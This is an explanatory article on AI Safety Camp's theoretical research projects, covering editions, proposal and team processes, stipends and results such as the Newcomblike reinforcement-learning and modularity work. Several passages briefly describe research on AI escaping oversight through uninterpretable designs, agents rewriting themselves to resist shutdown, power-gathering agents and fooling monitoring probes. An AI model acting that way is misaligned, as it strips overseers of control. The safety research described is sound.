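# Theoretical and conceptual research at AI Safety Camp's remote editions

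## What is AI Safety Camp, and which of its projects are theoretical?

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a non-profit, volunteer-based programme in which small teams work part-time and online for about three months on a project meant to make advanced AI less dangerous. A project lead (called a "research lead" in some earlier editions) proposes each project, picks the team and guides the work. The first camp took place in 2018, and the eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026.

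Most of the recent projects are experiments on trained AI models, policy work or campaigning. A smaller group is theoretical. Its teams try, for instance, to define what an agent is or to work out which assumptions an argument for AI catastrophe needs. Such work has a reputation for being slow, because a team can spend months finding the right question or definition before there is anything to prove. It is therefore unclear whether a team spread across time zones can make progress in three months of part-time work.

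### Purpose and participants

In its call for 2026 project leads, AI Safety Camp gave its aim as "ensuring future AIs are either reasonably safe or not built at all". Because that aim includes preventing unsafe AIs from being built, the camp has teams planning protests as well as teams studying neural networks.

The organisers judge the camp's success in two ways. In the funding appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp called itself "part incubator and part talent funnel". As an incubator, it helps people who already do research form collaborations that can outlast a single edition. As a talent funnel, it gives newcomers a concrete project to learn on and test their fit, meaning whether they are suited to a research career and want one. The distinction matters for theory teams because a team that never finds its theorem has failed as an incubated project, but may still have helped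 four or five people learn whether they should be doing this work.

The camp serves students and early-career researchers, according to *AI Safety Camp*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. They take part remotely, and AI Safety Camp has advertised the flexible hours as a way to try research alongside a degree or a day job. Participants' backgrounds vary widely. Marcel Mir joined AISC9 straight after a master's degree in technology law, while Erik Leklem came to AISC11 from a US government career in national security. Both worked on governance or public mobilisation. Theory projects usually call for more specific skills, such as comfort with proofs or philosophical argument.

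Leads do not need to be senior either. To lead a research project, someone needs only one year of a PhD, a research internship at an AI safety organisation or a completed training programme. The camp welcomes established researchers but does not depend on them, and the organisers have said they look for leads who might become well known later.

That is the main contrast with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the fellowship most often compared with the camp. MATS fellows work full-time for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, each with a mentor from a major lab, and can apply for an extension of six to twelve months. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory of training programmes, lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, with another $2,000 a week for computing. AISC11 had no general stipend. It asked for 10 hours a week over 14 weeks, or 140 hours per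 person, which is less than a third of the 480 hours a MATS fellow works on a 40-hour week before any extension. Newcomers to the camp may be guided by someone only a few years ahead of them, but they don't have to leave a job or move to another country.

### Editions and formats

The early editions of AI Safety Camp centred on a shared stay in one place. David Kristoffersson posted a proposal for a research camp in February 2018, and by that June Remmelt Ellen, who is still one of the organisers, was writing about the first camp in the past tense. These dates come from *AI Safety Camp*, a page that indexes posts about the camp on LessWrong, the forum where much informal AI safety research appears. Covid pushed AISC4 online at short notice in 2020, and remote editions, whose teams work together over the internet, became the norm.

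| Edition | When | Format | Known size | Who set the topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1, AISC2 | 2018 | In person | – | No project leads yet |
| AISC3 | 2019 | In person, in a Spanish hotel | – | No project leads yet |
| AISC4 | 2020 | Moved online because of Covid | – | No project leads yet |
| AISC5 | 2021 | Remote | – | No project leads yet |
| AISC6 | 2022 | Remote | – | Mentors |
| AISC7 | Between AISC6 and AISC8 | Planned in person | – | No project leads yet |
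| AISC8 | March–June 2023 | Remote | 14 teams | Project leads |
| AISC9 | January–April 2024 | Remote | 159 participants, 2 staff | Project leads |
| AISC10 | January–April 2025 | Remote | 32 projects | Project leads |
| AISC11 | January–April 2026 | Remote | 27 public projects | Project leads |
| AISC12 | Early 2027 | Remote | Team applications closed 29 November 2026 | Project leads |

Ellen considers AISC3 and AISC4 the weakest editions. He was burned out during the third, the pandemic disrupted the fourth, and both ran on very little money. One was in person and the other online, so his view of them isn't evidence against remote work itself.

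For theory, the change in who supplies the problems, shown in the last column of the table, probably matters more than the move online. At AISC6 the problems came from mentors, more experienced researchers who advise a team without necessarily working in it. From AISC8 onward they came from project leads, and the current rules require a lead to take an active part and spend at least 10 hours a week on the camp. Theoretical questions often change as people work on them, and under the newer arrangement the person who cares most about the question is there every week to notice. After eight editions, AI Safety Camp reported that it had "converged on a research lead format" through feedback from participants.

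The camp also grew under this format. Those first eight editions had 251 participants in 74 teams. AISC9 alone had 159, the most of any edition up to then, with the smallest staff. AISC10 drew 405 applications for 32 projects, 65 per cent more applications and 19 per cent more projects than AISC9. These figures imply that AISC9 had about 245 applications and 27 projects. AI Safety Camp advertised at least 29 projects to AISC9 applicants, so a few proposals may never have become teams.

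AISC11 was smaller again, with 27 public projects. Funding has limited the camp's size more than demand has. Before AISC11, the organisers told donors that two of them could host about 25 projects, but that they would need a third colleague to host 35.

### The organisers, and the camp at the end of 2026

Ellen ran AISC9 with Linda Linsefors, who had helped organise the first camp. Ellen handled projects to stop or pause AI development, and Linsefors handled the rest. Linsefors moved to an advisory role before AISC11. Robert Kralisch now coordinates what the camp calls conceptual and technical AI safety research, and Ellen still handles the stop/pause projects.

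Theory proposals therefore go to someone who does theory. In his LessWrong profile, *Robert Kralisch*, Kralisch gives his background as cognitive science and lists "conceptual clarity" among his research aims, by which he means settling what words like agency, intelligence and embodiment should refer to. Ellen is trying, with the philosopher Anders Sandberg, to formalise the claim that artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across the board, would be uncontrollable. The camp's feedback on proposals comes partly from these two, so their tastes presumably have some influence on which theory projects get a team.

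The next edition, AISC12, is going ahead. A version of cleverhack's listing dated 4 November 2026 had team applications opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. If AISC12 follows the previous edition's calendar, leads choose their teams in December and work begins in January 2027.

The fundraising appeal that Kralisch posted on the EA Forum in March 2026 gives the clearest picture of the camp's character. In it, AI Safety Camp promised to examine the assumptions behind research proposals more strictly and said it wanted to incubate neglected work, "particularly for slowing down AI development". It also asked for enough money to plan further ahead, citing the research agendas that return to the camp year after year. This last request is the most relevant to theory, because a half-right definition in April is much more useful if the same lead can return to it with a new team the following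 January.

### Which projects count as theoretical

AI Safety Camp groups its projects by purpose. The front page for its *11th edition* has headings for projects against building uncontrollable AI, projects on risk models, and projects on how AI models work internally. These headings don't separate theory from experiment, so identifying the theoretical projects requires looking at what each team hopes to produce.

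A **mathematical project** aims at a definition, a theorem, an algorithm or a formal model. Jeremy Gillen's team at AISC8, with five participants besides Gillen, is a clear case. Its subject was soft optimisation, the idea that an AI should stop short of pushing its objective to the maximum. The motivation is easy to state. Suppose an AI scores each possible action, and the score equals the action's true value plus some error:

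score = true value + error

If the AI always takes the action with the highest score, it tends to pick actions whose scores have large positive errors. The more actions it searches through, the larger the error it can find. This is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. A soft optimiser gives up some of the apparent gain to be less exposed to the error. How much it should give up, and when doing so helps at all, are mathematical questions whose answers depend on how the errors are distributed.

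A **conceptual project** aims to produce an argument, a distinction or a framework, mainly in words. At AISC11, Sean Herrington proposed to list the assumptions, many of them unspoken, that people disagree on when they argue about whether AI will cause human extinction. His team would then look for a minimal set sufficient for the conclusion. In AI Safety Camp's project list, the planned output is a post or a series of posts on LessWrong. Experiments might help show whether a given assumption is true, but they could not settle which assumptions belong in the set.

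An **empirical project** aims for experimental results, usually on trained models. Adrians Skapars led one at AISC11 on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag worrying behaviour. Probes can fail on data unlike their training data, or when someone tries to fool them. The team set out to learn when that happens and how to make probes more reliable. A newcomer can start on such a question in the first week because it is already clear what would count as an answer, and the project required little background knowledge. Gillen's and Herrington's teams had to do more work before they reached that point.

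Unlike the other labels, **agent foundations** names a subject. It is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are, with the aim of understanding advanced AI. The camp's example is the agent structure problem. Roughly, the problem is whether anything that reliably behaves like an agent must also be built like one, with something inside it that serves as goals and beliefs. Alex Altair published a first attempt at a formal statement in April 2024, as AISC9 was ending, in a post whose title begins "Towards a formalization". The work produced a better statement of the problem. Research in agent foundations can be mathematical or conceptual, and many theoretical projects, including Herrington's, fall outside it.

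Some proposals are borderline cases. Jobst Heitzig's team at AISC11 wanted to design AI agents that do not maximise any measure of what people want. Heitzig worried that a capable agent maximising a slightly wrong measure would do great harm and gather power for itself along the way. His agents would instead "softly" maximise the long-term power of humans, meaning roughly people's ability to pursue a very wide range of possible goals. To calculate this power, an agent needs a model of how its surroundings and the people in them behave, but it does not need to know their actual goals.

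This project is mathematical because it centres on a formal measure of power. But the plan also included implementing the agents in software, and how they behave in a test environment is an empirical question. Matt Farr's project started instead from a conceptual argument, that future AI might escape human oversight by moving to new designs that people cannot interpret. He asked his team to formalise the argument and sketch how one might test it.

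Based on the 27 summaries for AISC11, about four projects were mainly theoretical. Three were Herrington's, Heitzig's and Farr's. In the fourth, AI 2037, a researcher named Sahil and two co-leads explored why AI systems might keep struggling to act as coherent wholes even as they become more intelligent. Autostructures, which Groundless Alignment offered with AI 2037 in a set of three tracks, is arguably a fifth. Its participants were to design new kinds of software interface, some working and some speculative, based on a philosophical view about what AI is.

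Theory made up around a seventh of the edition on the narrower count, so the camp's overall career and publication figures mostly describe other kinds of work. Ellen has written, correctly, that most of the camp's projects are in "theoretical or applied safety", but that description combines the two.

The organisers are open to theoretical projects, so reluctance on their part does not explain the small share. Their call for leads lists deconfusion research, which aims to clarify muddled concepts, among the work they want. The AISC11 front page also presents a range of opinions about what good safety research is, from the view that aligning an AI with someone's wishes is not too hard to the view that it is impossible. One of these opinions is "We don't know WTF we're doing, so we should do some basic research".

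## How does a project get from a proposal to a final presentation?

An AISC11 project took almost eight months from the call for leads to the final presentations, and the team worked together for less than half of that time. Kralisch and Ellen posted the call on 6 September 2025. The later dates in the table come from that call and from the revised calendar that AI Safety Camp put on its front page.

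| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 September 2025 | Organisers post the call for leads |
| 28 September | Leads submit draft proposals |
| 19 October | Leads submit refined proposals |
| 1 November | Organisers list the accepted projects and open team applications |
| 23 November | Team applications close |
| 21 December | Leads finish choosing their teams |
| 10–11 January 2026 | Opening weekend |
| 12 January – 19 April | Teams work and meet weekly |
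| 24–27 April (provisional) | Final presentations |

The organisers listed the projects a week later than planned and moved the deadline for team applications to match. They did not move the 21 December deadline, so leads had four weeks instead of five to pick a team.

A lead who applied on the day of the deadline still had 15 weeks before work began, slightly longer than the 14 weeks the team then had for the project. A theorist can use that time to find out whether the question makes sense before several other people depend on it.

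### Writing the proposal

Research leads need only the modest qualifications described earlier, and the organisers will consider other research experience. Leads of stop/pause projects must have overseen similar work, or send AI Safety Camp a solid plan for recruiting teammates who have. A lead can use someone else's idea, with credit, but must understand it and know why it is worth pursuing. Applicants for AISC11 could submit two proposals but lead only one project.

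A project idea can count for more than the applicant's CV. Tristan Williams, a former project lead, commented on AI Safety Camp's funding page that he probably lacked the experience to lead a project at SPAR, another AI safety research programme. He thought the camp had judged his application largely on the idea.

AI Safety Camp gives applicants a template and tells them to write for a prospective team member. It starts with a summary of 50 to 200 words. The longer part covers:

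- the theory of change, meaning how the project's success would reduce the risk from advanced AI
- the assumptions about AI and society behind that theory
- the steps of the project, starting with the first
- a backup plan
- the most and least ambitious versions of the project

Leads also say what the team will produce by the end, what harm the project might do, and what skills they need. A team normally has three to five people, including the lead. The template links to four accepted AISC9 proposals as examples. Judging by their titles, one was about law and training data and three were about language models, so they offer little help to a theorist.

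Abram Demski's AISC10 project on tiling agents concerns an agent that can modify itself, or more generally a "predecessor" that can modify its "successor". In its AISC10 project list, AI Safety Camp defined tiling roughly this way: a set of properties tiles if, whenever predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them. For example, if willingness to be switched off tiles, an agent that has it won't rewrite itself into one that resists being switched off. Demski described the search for tiling results as mainly a search for conditions under which one intelligence can trust another, including its own later self.

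A theory of change is easy to begin, because it starts with the project's motivations. Demski gave three: finding when AI systems will want to keep their safety-relevant properties, finding when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and testing theories of rational choice for consistency. The assumptions are harder, because a theorem about idealised agents helps only if something like it holds for the AI systems that companies build.

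The first step is even harder for a team working on tiling, which has to choose formal models of an agent and of trust before it knows which theorems it can prove with them. Benjamin Kolb's empirical project on soft optimisation, in the same edition, could start by implementing an existing definition, quantilisation. Quantilisation means taking a reference distribution over possible actions and sampling from its best-scoring fraction, instead of always picking the single best action.

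Backup plans are harder to write for theoretical projects than for experimental ones. An experimenter whose model turns out to be too expensive can switch to a smaller one, but a theorist usually can't name the second-best definition in October, because finding it requires learning how the first one fails. The most honest backup plan may be to publish the failure, since a counterexample to a natural definition saves the next team from trying it.

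The question about ambition suits theoretical projects better. A lead working on tiling could propose a result for one narrow class of agents as the least ambitious version, and general conditions for human trust in AI as the most ambitious. The team would then have something to finish even if it couldn't solve the general problem.

Some theoretical projects start with their definitions already in place. Matthias G. Mayer's AISC10 team planned to extend Factored Space Models, a framework for working out causal relationships, including deterministic ones. The framework already had a central definition, of when two variables are structurally independent, and a paper close to release. The proposal could therefore list applications, which made it much closer to an ordinary project plan.

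### Feedback and acceptance

The organiser whose ideas fit the proposal best comments on the first draft, and former leads and a few other trusted people may comment too. Everyone who applies on time gets at least one call with someone from the camp. Leads then have until the second deadline to revise their proposals, and the organisers judge only the revised version.

For AISC11, Kralisch gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19, according to the donation page AI Safety Camp put up before the edition. If he did most of this in the three weeks between the deadlines, he handled about ten proposals a week. That is enough time to ask what a term means or why a result would matter, but probably not to check whether a proposed formalism works.

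The organisers judge the refined proposal on its theory of change, its plan and fit with the format, its possible harms, and the lead's skills and commitment. A project fits the format if a remote team could do it in three months, and the organisers suggest that leads with very ambitious projects choose a smaller goal for the camp. This advice is useful for theoretical projects but risky, since a special case may be easy because it leaves out whatever made the general problem hard, and only someone who knows the problem well can tell whether it does.

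The organisers mainly look for the risk that a project will speed up progress in AI capabilities, and they reject projects that they think would add more to capabilities than to safety. A project to define trust is unlikely to be rejected for this reason, but Johannes C. Mayer's AISC10 project is a less obvious case. It aimed to design the algorithms of intelligence directly, instead of letting training "grow" a system, so that people could reason about the result. Mayer argued that this would be safer because the system would be understandable and would not modify its own algorithms. But an algorithm that learned good models of the world would also interest people who wanted to build more powerful AI, so successful theoretical work can carry the same risk as an experiment.

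### Choosing a team

Accepted proposals go on the camp's website, where people apply to particular projects or fill in one general application for all of them. The project lead reads the applications and chooses the participants.

Leads of mathematical projects can ask for knowledge that is fairly easy to check. Heitzig wanted everyone on his AISC11 team to have a solid grasp of Python and of Markov decision processes, a standard way to model a series of choices with uncertain outcomes. He also wanted people who could state an idea clearly in words, mathematical notation and code.

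Leads of conceptual projects asked more about temperament. In AI Safety Camp's list of AISC11 projects, Herrington looked for people who question their own assumptions, and suggested that applicants ask themselves when they last changed their minds about something significant. Farr valued people who could work independently "without consistent ground truths". Sahil and his co-leads told readers of AI 2037 that finding its unusual style engaging was a good reason to apply. These traits are sensible to want but hard to judge from an application form, and a lead who chooses badly may not notice until February.

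A theoretical project also depends more on its lead. Two projects on the AISC10 list, a policy paper on pausing large AI training runs and a video campaign, needed to find a lead before they could go ahead. A competent newcomer could have run either one from its existing plan. That is hard to imagine for tiling agents, where much of the plan consists of the lead's sense of which definitions are promising.

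### The working weeks

The programme starts with an opening weekend. At AISC9, the start included a first team meeting and one-on-one chats. Teams then meet weekly and arrange their own working hours.

AI Safety Camp has raised the number of hours it expects from team members. At AISC9, it asked for at least five hours a week, or 75 hours each over 15 weeks, and let leads favour applicants who could give more. By AISC11, the minimum was ten hours a week, including meetings, which nearly doubled the total.

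AISC9 teams also had a separate coordinator. Under the current template, a lead may recruit someone to handle administration but remains responsible for any task that person fails to do. This matters in a theory team because the lead is often best placed to do the hardest thinking and can lose part of those ten hours to scheduling.

Work on a definition is also harder to divide than empirical work, where each team member can run a different experiment between meetings. Members can still read earlier attempts, work through examples or look for counterexamples. Chris Leong, who led a project on "wise AI advisors" at AISC10, let his team choose any project within the topic and warned applicants that they would need to be independent.

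Leong had proposed to train AI advisors by having them imitate people whom he and others considered wise, but during the project he decided that he should work on wise AI advisors in general and on building a research field around them. He told AI Safety Camp's donors that team members found reading and ideas he would have missed, and that the weekly meetings made him do work he would otherwise have put off. This is one lead's account, given in support of a fundraiser, but the benefit is plausible, since a part-time theorist working alone can easily neglect a difficult question for a month.

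Some leads have added optional in-person time to the remote programme. Ellen's AISC10 project sought a mathematical proof of the uncontrollability claim, and its plan included a day at a whiteboard with Sandberg in Oxford or Stockholm and possibly a co-working weekend later. For the same edition, AI Safety Camp told leads that they could apply to stay at the EA Hotel in Blackpool, England, and could favour team members able to join them there.

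At the end, teams present their work online. AISC9 spread its presentations over four days, and the organisers planned an online conference for AISC11. AI Safety Camp also publishes results, and its collection of AISC10 outputs lists each project's team and summarises its work.

A theory team may reach this point with a definition it is only partly convinced of. The organisers advise people not to commit in advance to anything beyond the official end, but they encourage teams that work well together to continue. Leads of open-ended projects therefore need to plan a result for April, while hoping the work will continue afterwards.

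### Stipends and what "volunteer" means

The camp does not employ participants and promises most of them no money. The organisers draw salaries when there are funds. Their appeal for AISC11 budgeted $30,500 each for Kralisch and Ellen.

For AISC10, the organisers hoped to pay each lead $1,500 and each team member $1,000 for the whole programme. AI Safety Camp estimated that this would cost $185,000, based on a guess of 40 leads and 120 members. The money fell short, so the organisers paid in a fixed order and offered stipends only to people who said one would help their work. Leads came first, at a cost of up to $36,000, followed by members in low-income countries, at up to $28,000. The camp did not have the money to pay the remaining members, which would have cost up to $78,000 more.

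AISC11 had no money for stipends when its call went out. The organisers said that even if a grant arrived in October, they could pay only participants living in low-income countries. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later agreed to match donations, partly to cover those stipends.

The organisers see stipends as a way to secure commitment and spare young researchers a side job. Leong said his stipend made him less anxious about money and let him concentrate on the project. Theory needs little computing power, so a theory team mainly needs its members' time, which is unpaid without stipends.

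### How strict should selection be?

Leong was grateful to the camp but wanted it to filter projects more. He thought the organisers avoided judging which research directions were worthwhile because they saw participants as adults who could decide for themselves, and that this expected too much of people new to the field. He argued that requiring every project to have a strong theory of impact would teach newcomers how to think about impact. Linda Linsefors replied that the camp already required a theory of impact that made sense, as one of its main criteria.

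They were talking about different thresholds, since a theory of impact can make sense without being strong. Elsewhere in the discussion, AI Safety Camp's Linsefors explained that the organisers accept every project that meets a minimum standard. Projects had not competed for places. She expected people to disagree sharply about which ones were good, and thought a newcomer would usually learn more from a mediocre project than from being left alone. The organisers were strictest about projects that might do harm.

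Leong's worry applies especially to theoretical projects. Experimental results often expose a bad idea, but a newcomer to a conceptual project can spend three months learning to talk fluently about confused ideas. Requiring a strong theory of impact could be the wrong remedy, since basic research often has a long and uncertain path to any use. It would make more sense to ask project leads what has to be true for their question to be worth answering, and what would persuade them to drop it.

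Before AISC11, the organisers said they wanted more time to guide applicants in examining their core assumptions. In its appeal for AISC12, online by January 2026, AI Safety Camp promised to make this examination stricter as part of the application process. The template already includes a question about assumptions, so the change would be in how rigorously the organisers test the answers. It is not yet clear whether they have made this change.

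## What did theoretical teams produce before project leads took over?

At the first camp, participants who already knew the field proposed topics and gathered teams around them. Later camps admitted people who had spent less time thinking about what to work on, and the organisers found a suitable mentor for at most a few teams per edition. At AISC6, the mentors chose the problems. Ellen described these changes, which all came before AISC8, in a comment on *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), an assessment by the outside researcher Charlie Steiner that drew on interviews with participants and mentors.

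These were the main theoretical projects of the period. Several also involved some programming.

| Edition | Format | Subject | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC1 | In person | Learning in Newcomblike environments | Conference paper |
| AISC2 | In person | Detecting corrupted rewards | Workshop paper and software |
| AISC3 | In person | Agents that tamper with their own rewards | Workshop paper |
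| AISC4 | Online | Goal-directedness | Two series of posts |
| AISC5 | Remote | Pessimistic agents | Software |
| AISC5 | Remote | Balancing several objectives | Journal article and posts |
| AISC6 | Remote | Modularity | Five posts |
| AISC6 | Remote | Avoiding harmful side effects | Post on open problems |
| AISC7 | In-person retreat | Whether advanced AI can be kept safe at all | Essays |

Each of the first three editions led to a theoretical paper, while most of the remote editions did not. But the early participants tended to know more about the field before they arrived, and one of the papers took years to finish.

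### The Newcomblike paper

James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse started that paper at AISC1 in early 2018. It came out in December 2020, and NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, chose it for a spotlight presentation in 2021. AISC1 wasn't remote, so the paper isn't evidence about remote camps, but it is a good example of a successful theory project.

In a Newcomblike problem, the outcome depends on how the agent makes decisions as well as on what it does, usually because someone predicts its choice. The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone.

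In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied how value-based learners behave in such environments. These AI systems learn by trial and error, estimating the reward from each action and coming to favour the action with the highest estimate. The usual theory of such learners assumes that the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, the rule that sets how likely it is to take each action. In a Newcomblike environment, the rewards can depend on the policy itself.

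The central result is that a value-based learner can only settle on a *ratifiable* policy, meaning one where every action the agent ever chooses is optimal given that it has that policy. Roughly, if the policy settles down, so do the rewards that depend on it, and a learner that keeps trying every action will eventually estimate those rewards correctly. If its policy still included an inferior action, the learner would then drop that action, so the policy would not have settled.

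A small example shows why this can be bad for the agent. Suppose the transparent box holds 1 unit and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy, but it can't foresee the result of a random choice. It simulates one choice from the policy and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p, and the average rewards are:

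opaque box only = 10p

both boxes = 10p + 1

| p | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Taking both boxes earns 1 unit more at every value of p, so the learner shifts towards it. As it does, the predictor fills the opaque box less often, and the average reward falls from 5.5 units to 1 for a learner that starts at p = 0.5. Always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, but always taking the opaque box alone would earn ten times as much. Even a learner that started with the best policy would abandon it after trying both boxes and getting 11 units.

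Bell and colleagues also proved that a ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but that a learner sometimes cannot converge to it, and so cannot converge at all. For example, suppose a pursuer predicts which of two cities the agent will flee to and waits there. Each city becomes more dangerous the more likely the agent is to choose it, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each half the time. A learner that nearly always picks whichever city currently looks safer keeps switching between them and never adopts that policy.

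*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate whole policies instead of only learning the values of actions in a fixed environment. For simple Newcomblike problems, the paper then implements agents that choose according to the worst expected outcome across a set of possible environments.

The camp brought the four authors together to work on a tractable question, but most of the time between their first meeting and the NeurIPS presentation fell outside the camp. A remote team could in principle work the same way, as long as its members stayed together.

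### Goal-directedness at AISC4

The goal-directedness team mostly stayed together. At AISC4, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman, Michele Campolo and Sabrina Tang worked on what it means for a system to pursue a goal. The question matters because many arguments about dangerous AI assume that the AI will pursue a goal, and that assumption is hard to test without knowing what it means.

One of the team's ideas was that a system can be focused on a goal and still be bad at achieving it. A weak chess player, for instance, is still trying to win, so measuring focus only by results would confuse having a goal with being competent. The team wrote a series of posts around this idea, and the last five appeared after the camp. Shimi, Collman and Campolo then continued without Tang and published another series, *Understanding Goal Directedness*.

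This looks like a success for online conceptual work, though the camp accounts for little of the amount written. Shimi was already focused on goal-directedness when he applied, and in Ellen's opinion, he would probably have written about as much without the camp. The camp may have mattered more by giving him collaborators, since two of the three stayed on.

### Caution and compromise at AISC5

The pessimistic-agents team at AISC5 had a much clearer task because it started from an existing theoretical result. In 2020, Marcus Hutter and the team's mentor, Michael Cohen, had proposed an agent that assumes the worst about unfamiliar situations and asks a safe human mentor for help. The proposal included safety and performance guarantees, but no one could compute what the agent would do except in very simple environments.

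Jamie Bernardi, David Reber, Magdalena Wache, Peter Barnett and Max Clarke looked for a practical approximation. Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimate of the long-run reward from each action. The team's version keeps a distribution of estimates and acts on a low quantile, a value that the true reward will probably exceed.

Suppose the agent thinks a shortcut has an 80 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth nothing. Its average value is 8, so an ordinary learner would prefer it to a safe path worth 6. An agent that uses the 10 per cent quantile values the shortcut at 0 and takes the safe path.

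The team tested its agent in a small grid with cliffs around the edge. The agent never fell off, gradually stopped asking for help, and came to outperform a mentor that acted safely but at random. This shows that the method can work where there are few possible situations, but a grid is very different from the settings that motivated the original proposal. Some members planned to continue with harder tasks. The camp's output record lists code but no paper. The camp's December 2024 appeal, *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11*, lists a $3,000 follow-on grant for the project.

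A second AISC5 team, Robert Klassert, Roland Pihlakas and Ben Smith, got further towards publication with its work on balancing objectives. They wanted an agent that would not sacrifice one objective entirely to do well on another. Adding up the scores allows this, while ranking the objectives strictly lets the most important one override all the others. The team explored intermediate functions, which penalise a bad score on any objective more heavily than they reward a good one. In a test environment called BreakableBottles, one of these functions outperformed the leading method that ranks objectives, across a range of penalties.

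The work continued through the next two editions and led to an article in *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. It is the clearest case of a remote theoretical project from this period reaching a journal, and the project included experiments as well as theory.

### The modularity project at AISC6

Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall, mentored by John Wentworth, worked on modularity, a much less settled problem. In *Selection Theorems*, McDougall (2022) introduced the project as research into how to measure modularity and what selects for it.

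A selection theorem is a claim about what structure a selection process tends to produce. The process might be evolution, which favours organisms that reproduce, or neural network training, which favours settings that score well on a task. An ideal theorem would give the conditions under which any such process produces systems made of distinct parts.

Organisms usually have distinct parts. The cells in a person's liver, for example, interact more with each other than with the rest of the body. But when researchers evolve small neural networks in simulation, everything usually ends up connected to everything else. The team wanted to know what real evolution does that these simulations leave out.

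The answer could matter for AI safety because people find separate parts easier to understand. If an AI kept its goals in one identifiable module, researchers might be able to inspect or even preserve them. The team imagined freezing a weak AI's good goals while the rest of it became more capable. They highly doubted this would work, and offered it only to show why the basic research might be useful.

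#### The hypothesis

The leading explanation in biology was *modularly varying goals*, which holds that environments change one part at a time. The climate may get colder while the food supply stays the same, so an organism with a separate system for regulating temperature can adapt without disturbing its digestion.

The team tried to define precisely when a change from one task to another is modular. The change is modular if there are two networks, one that performs the first task perfectly and one that performs the second perfectly, whose parameters differ only within a single module.

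This explains why modularity might help. If the module contains a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the new task means searching a tenth as many dimensions. In a network without modules, almost every parameter might have to change.

A reader soon found a problem with the definition. Networks often have many more parameters than they need. If a network can perform any of the tasks with 10 per cent of its parameters, then every change counts as modular, because only that 10 per cent has to change. The team agreed that this was a good point but had no immediate fix.

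Measuring a network's modularity was similarly difficult. The team started with Q, a score from network theory. For a given division of the network into modules, Q is the share of links that lie within modules minus the share expected by chance. For example, if two triangles are joined by a single link and each triangle is a module, six of the seven links lie within modules. Half would be expected by chance, so Q = 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. The team searched for the division with the highest Q and adjusted that score for the scores of random networks.

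#### The failed replication

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had published the main experimental support for the hypothesis in 2005. They evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns in an image four pixels wide and two high. With a fixed goal, such as detecting whether a pattern appeared on the left *and* on the right, the networks evolved tangled connections. But when the goal alternated every few training cycles between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined their outputs, which was the only part that had to change when the goal did.

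Bushnaq, Griffin and McDougall tried to reproduce this and got tangled networks in both conditions. Changing the mutation rate, population size and selection method made no difference. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, since a general principle of evolution shouldn't depend on small details of a simulation. It is weaker evidence against the 2005 result itself, because the team had used a simpler way of choosing which networks reproduced and hadn't yet tried Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which used logic circuits.

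A 2013 study of almost the same image task suggested a possible explanation. The researchers kept the goal fixed but penalised networks for having many connections, and modular networks evolved. When they then changed the goal once, from "and" to "or", these networks adapted faster than non-modular ones.

The team concluded that switching repeatedly between the same two goals might not encourage modularity, because evolution has time to find a tangled network that is very good at that particular switch. Modularity should be more useful when a change is new. To test this, one could vary the goal at random so that the network never saw the same version twice. For example, a network might have to recognise two handwritten digits and add them with different weights each time, so that the recognition tasks stayed the same while the final calculation changed.

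This improved on the original question, although the team had no experimental result to support it yet. The team also acknowledged a less interesting explanation, that its simulation couldn't find modular solutions.

According to LessWrong, the first two posts appeared on 4 April 2022. The team had produced them in about ten weeks of part-time work, which it thought was fast for agent-foundations research by people new to the field. The approach in the posts was roughly the second or third the team had tried.

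#### The search for a better definition

In its next post, the team listed ten experiments that it hoped other people would run. The team had plenty of ideas, but only one member was programming experiments. In one encouraging early result, modular solutions in simple networks seemed to tolerate small changes to their parameters better than non-modular ones did.

But a theorem about modularity needs a good definition of modularity, and two of the available measures could give opposite results for the same network. Daniel Filan, who had co-written research that found modules in modern networks, told the team that a rerun with a different measure had found no more modularity than chance would produce. So part of the contrast the team had set out to explain might have come from how researchers measured modularity.

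In a July 2022 post, the team argued that Q measures the wrong thing because it counts connections, and two strong connections can cancel each other out and transmit nothing. A better measure would track the information that one part of a network sends to another.

Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, doesn't quite do this. For example, a network might count the ducks in a picture and separately count the shadows. If ducks cast many of the shadows, the two counts will be related even though neither part of the network communicates with the other. Someone relying on mutual information would wrongly conclude that the parts were not separate modules.

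The team proposed intervening on part B. This meant running the network normally to record B's usual activity, then running it again with B set to values from its usual range that were unrelated to the current input, and checking whether part C responded. In the duck example, changing the duck counter would leave the shadow count unchanged, so the test would correctly treat them as separate.

The team had checked this only on a simple thought experiment with coin tosses. It didn't know exactly which values to set B to, and trying every possible division of a large network would take far too much computation. It also began to doubt that modules were groups of neurons at all, since a single neuron can take part in several unrelated calculations.

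By this point, the project had made useful progress on a confused question, but it had not produced a selection theorem or explained when modularity arises. It had found reasons to distrust both the main experiment behind its hypothesis and the usual measure of modularity, and it had a candidate replacement for that measure.

### What came of the modularity project

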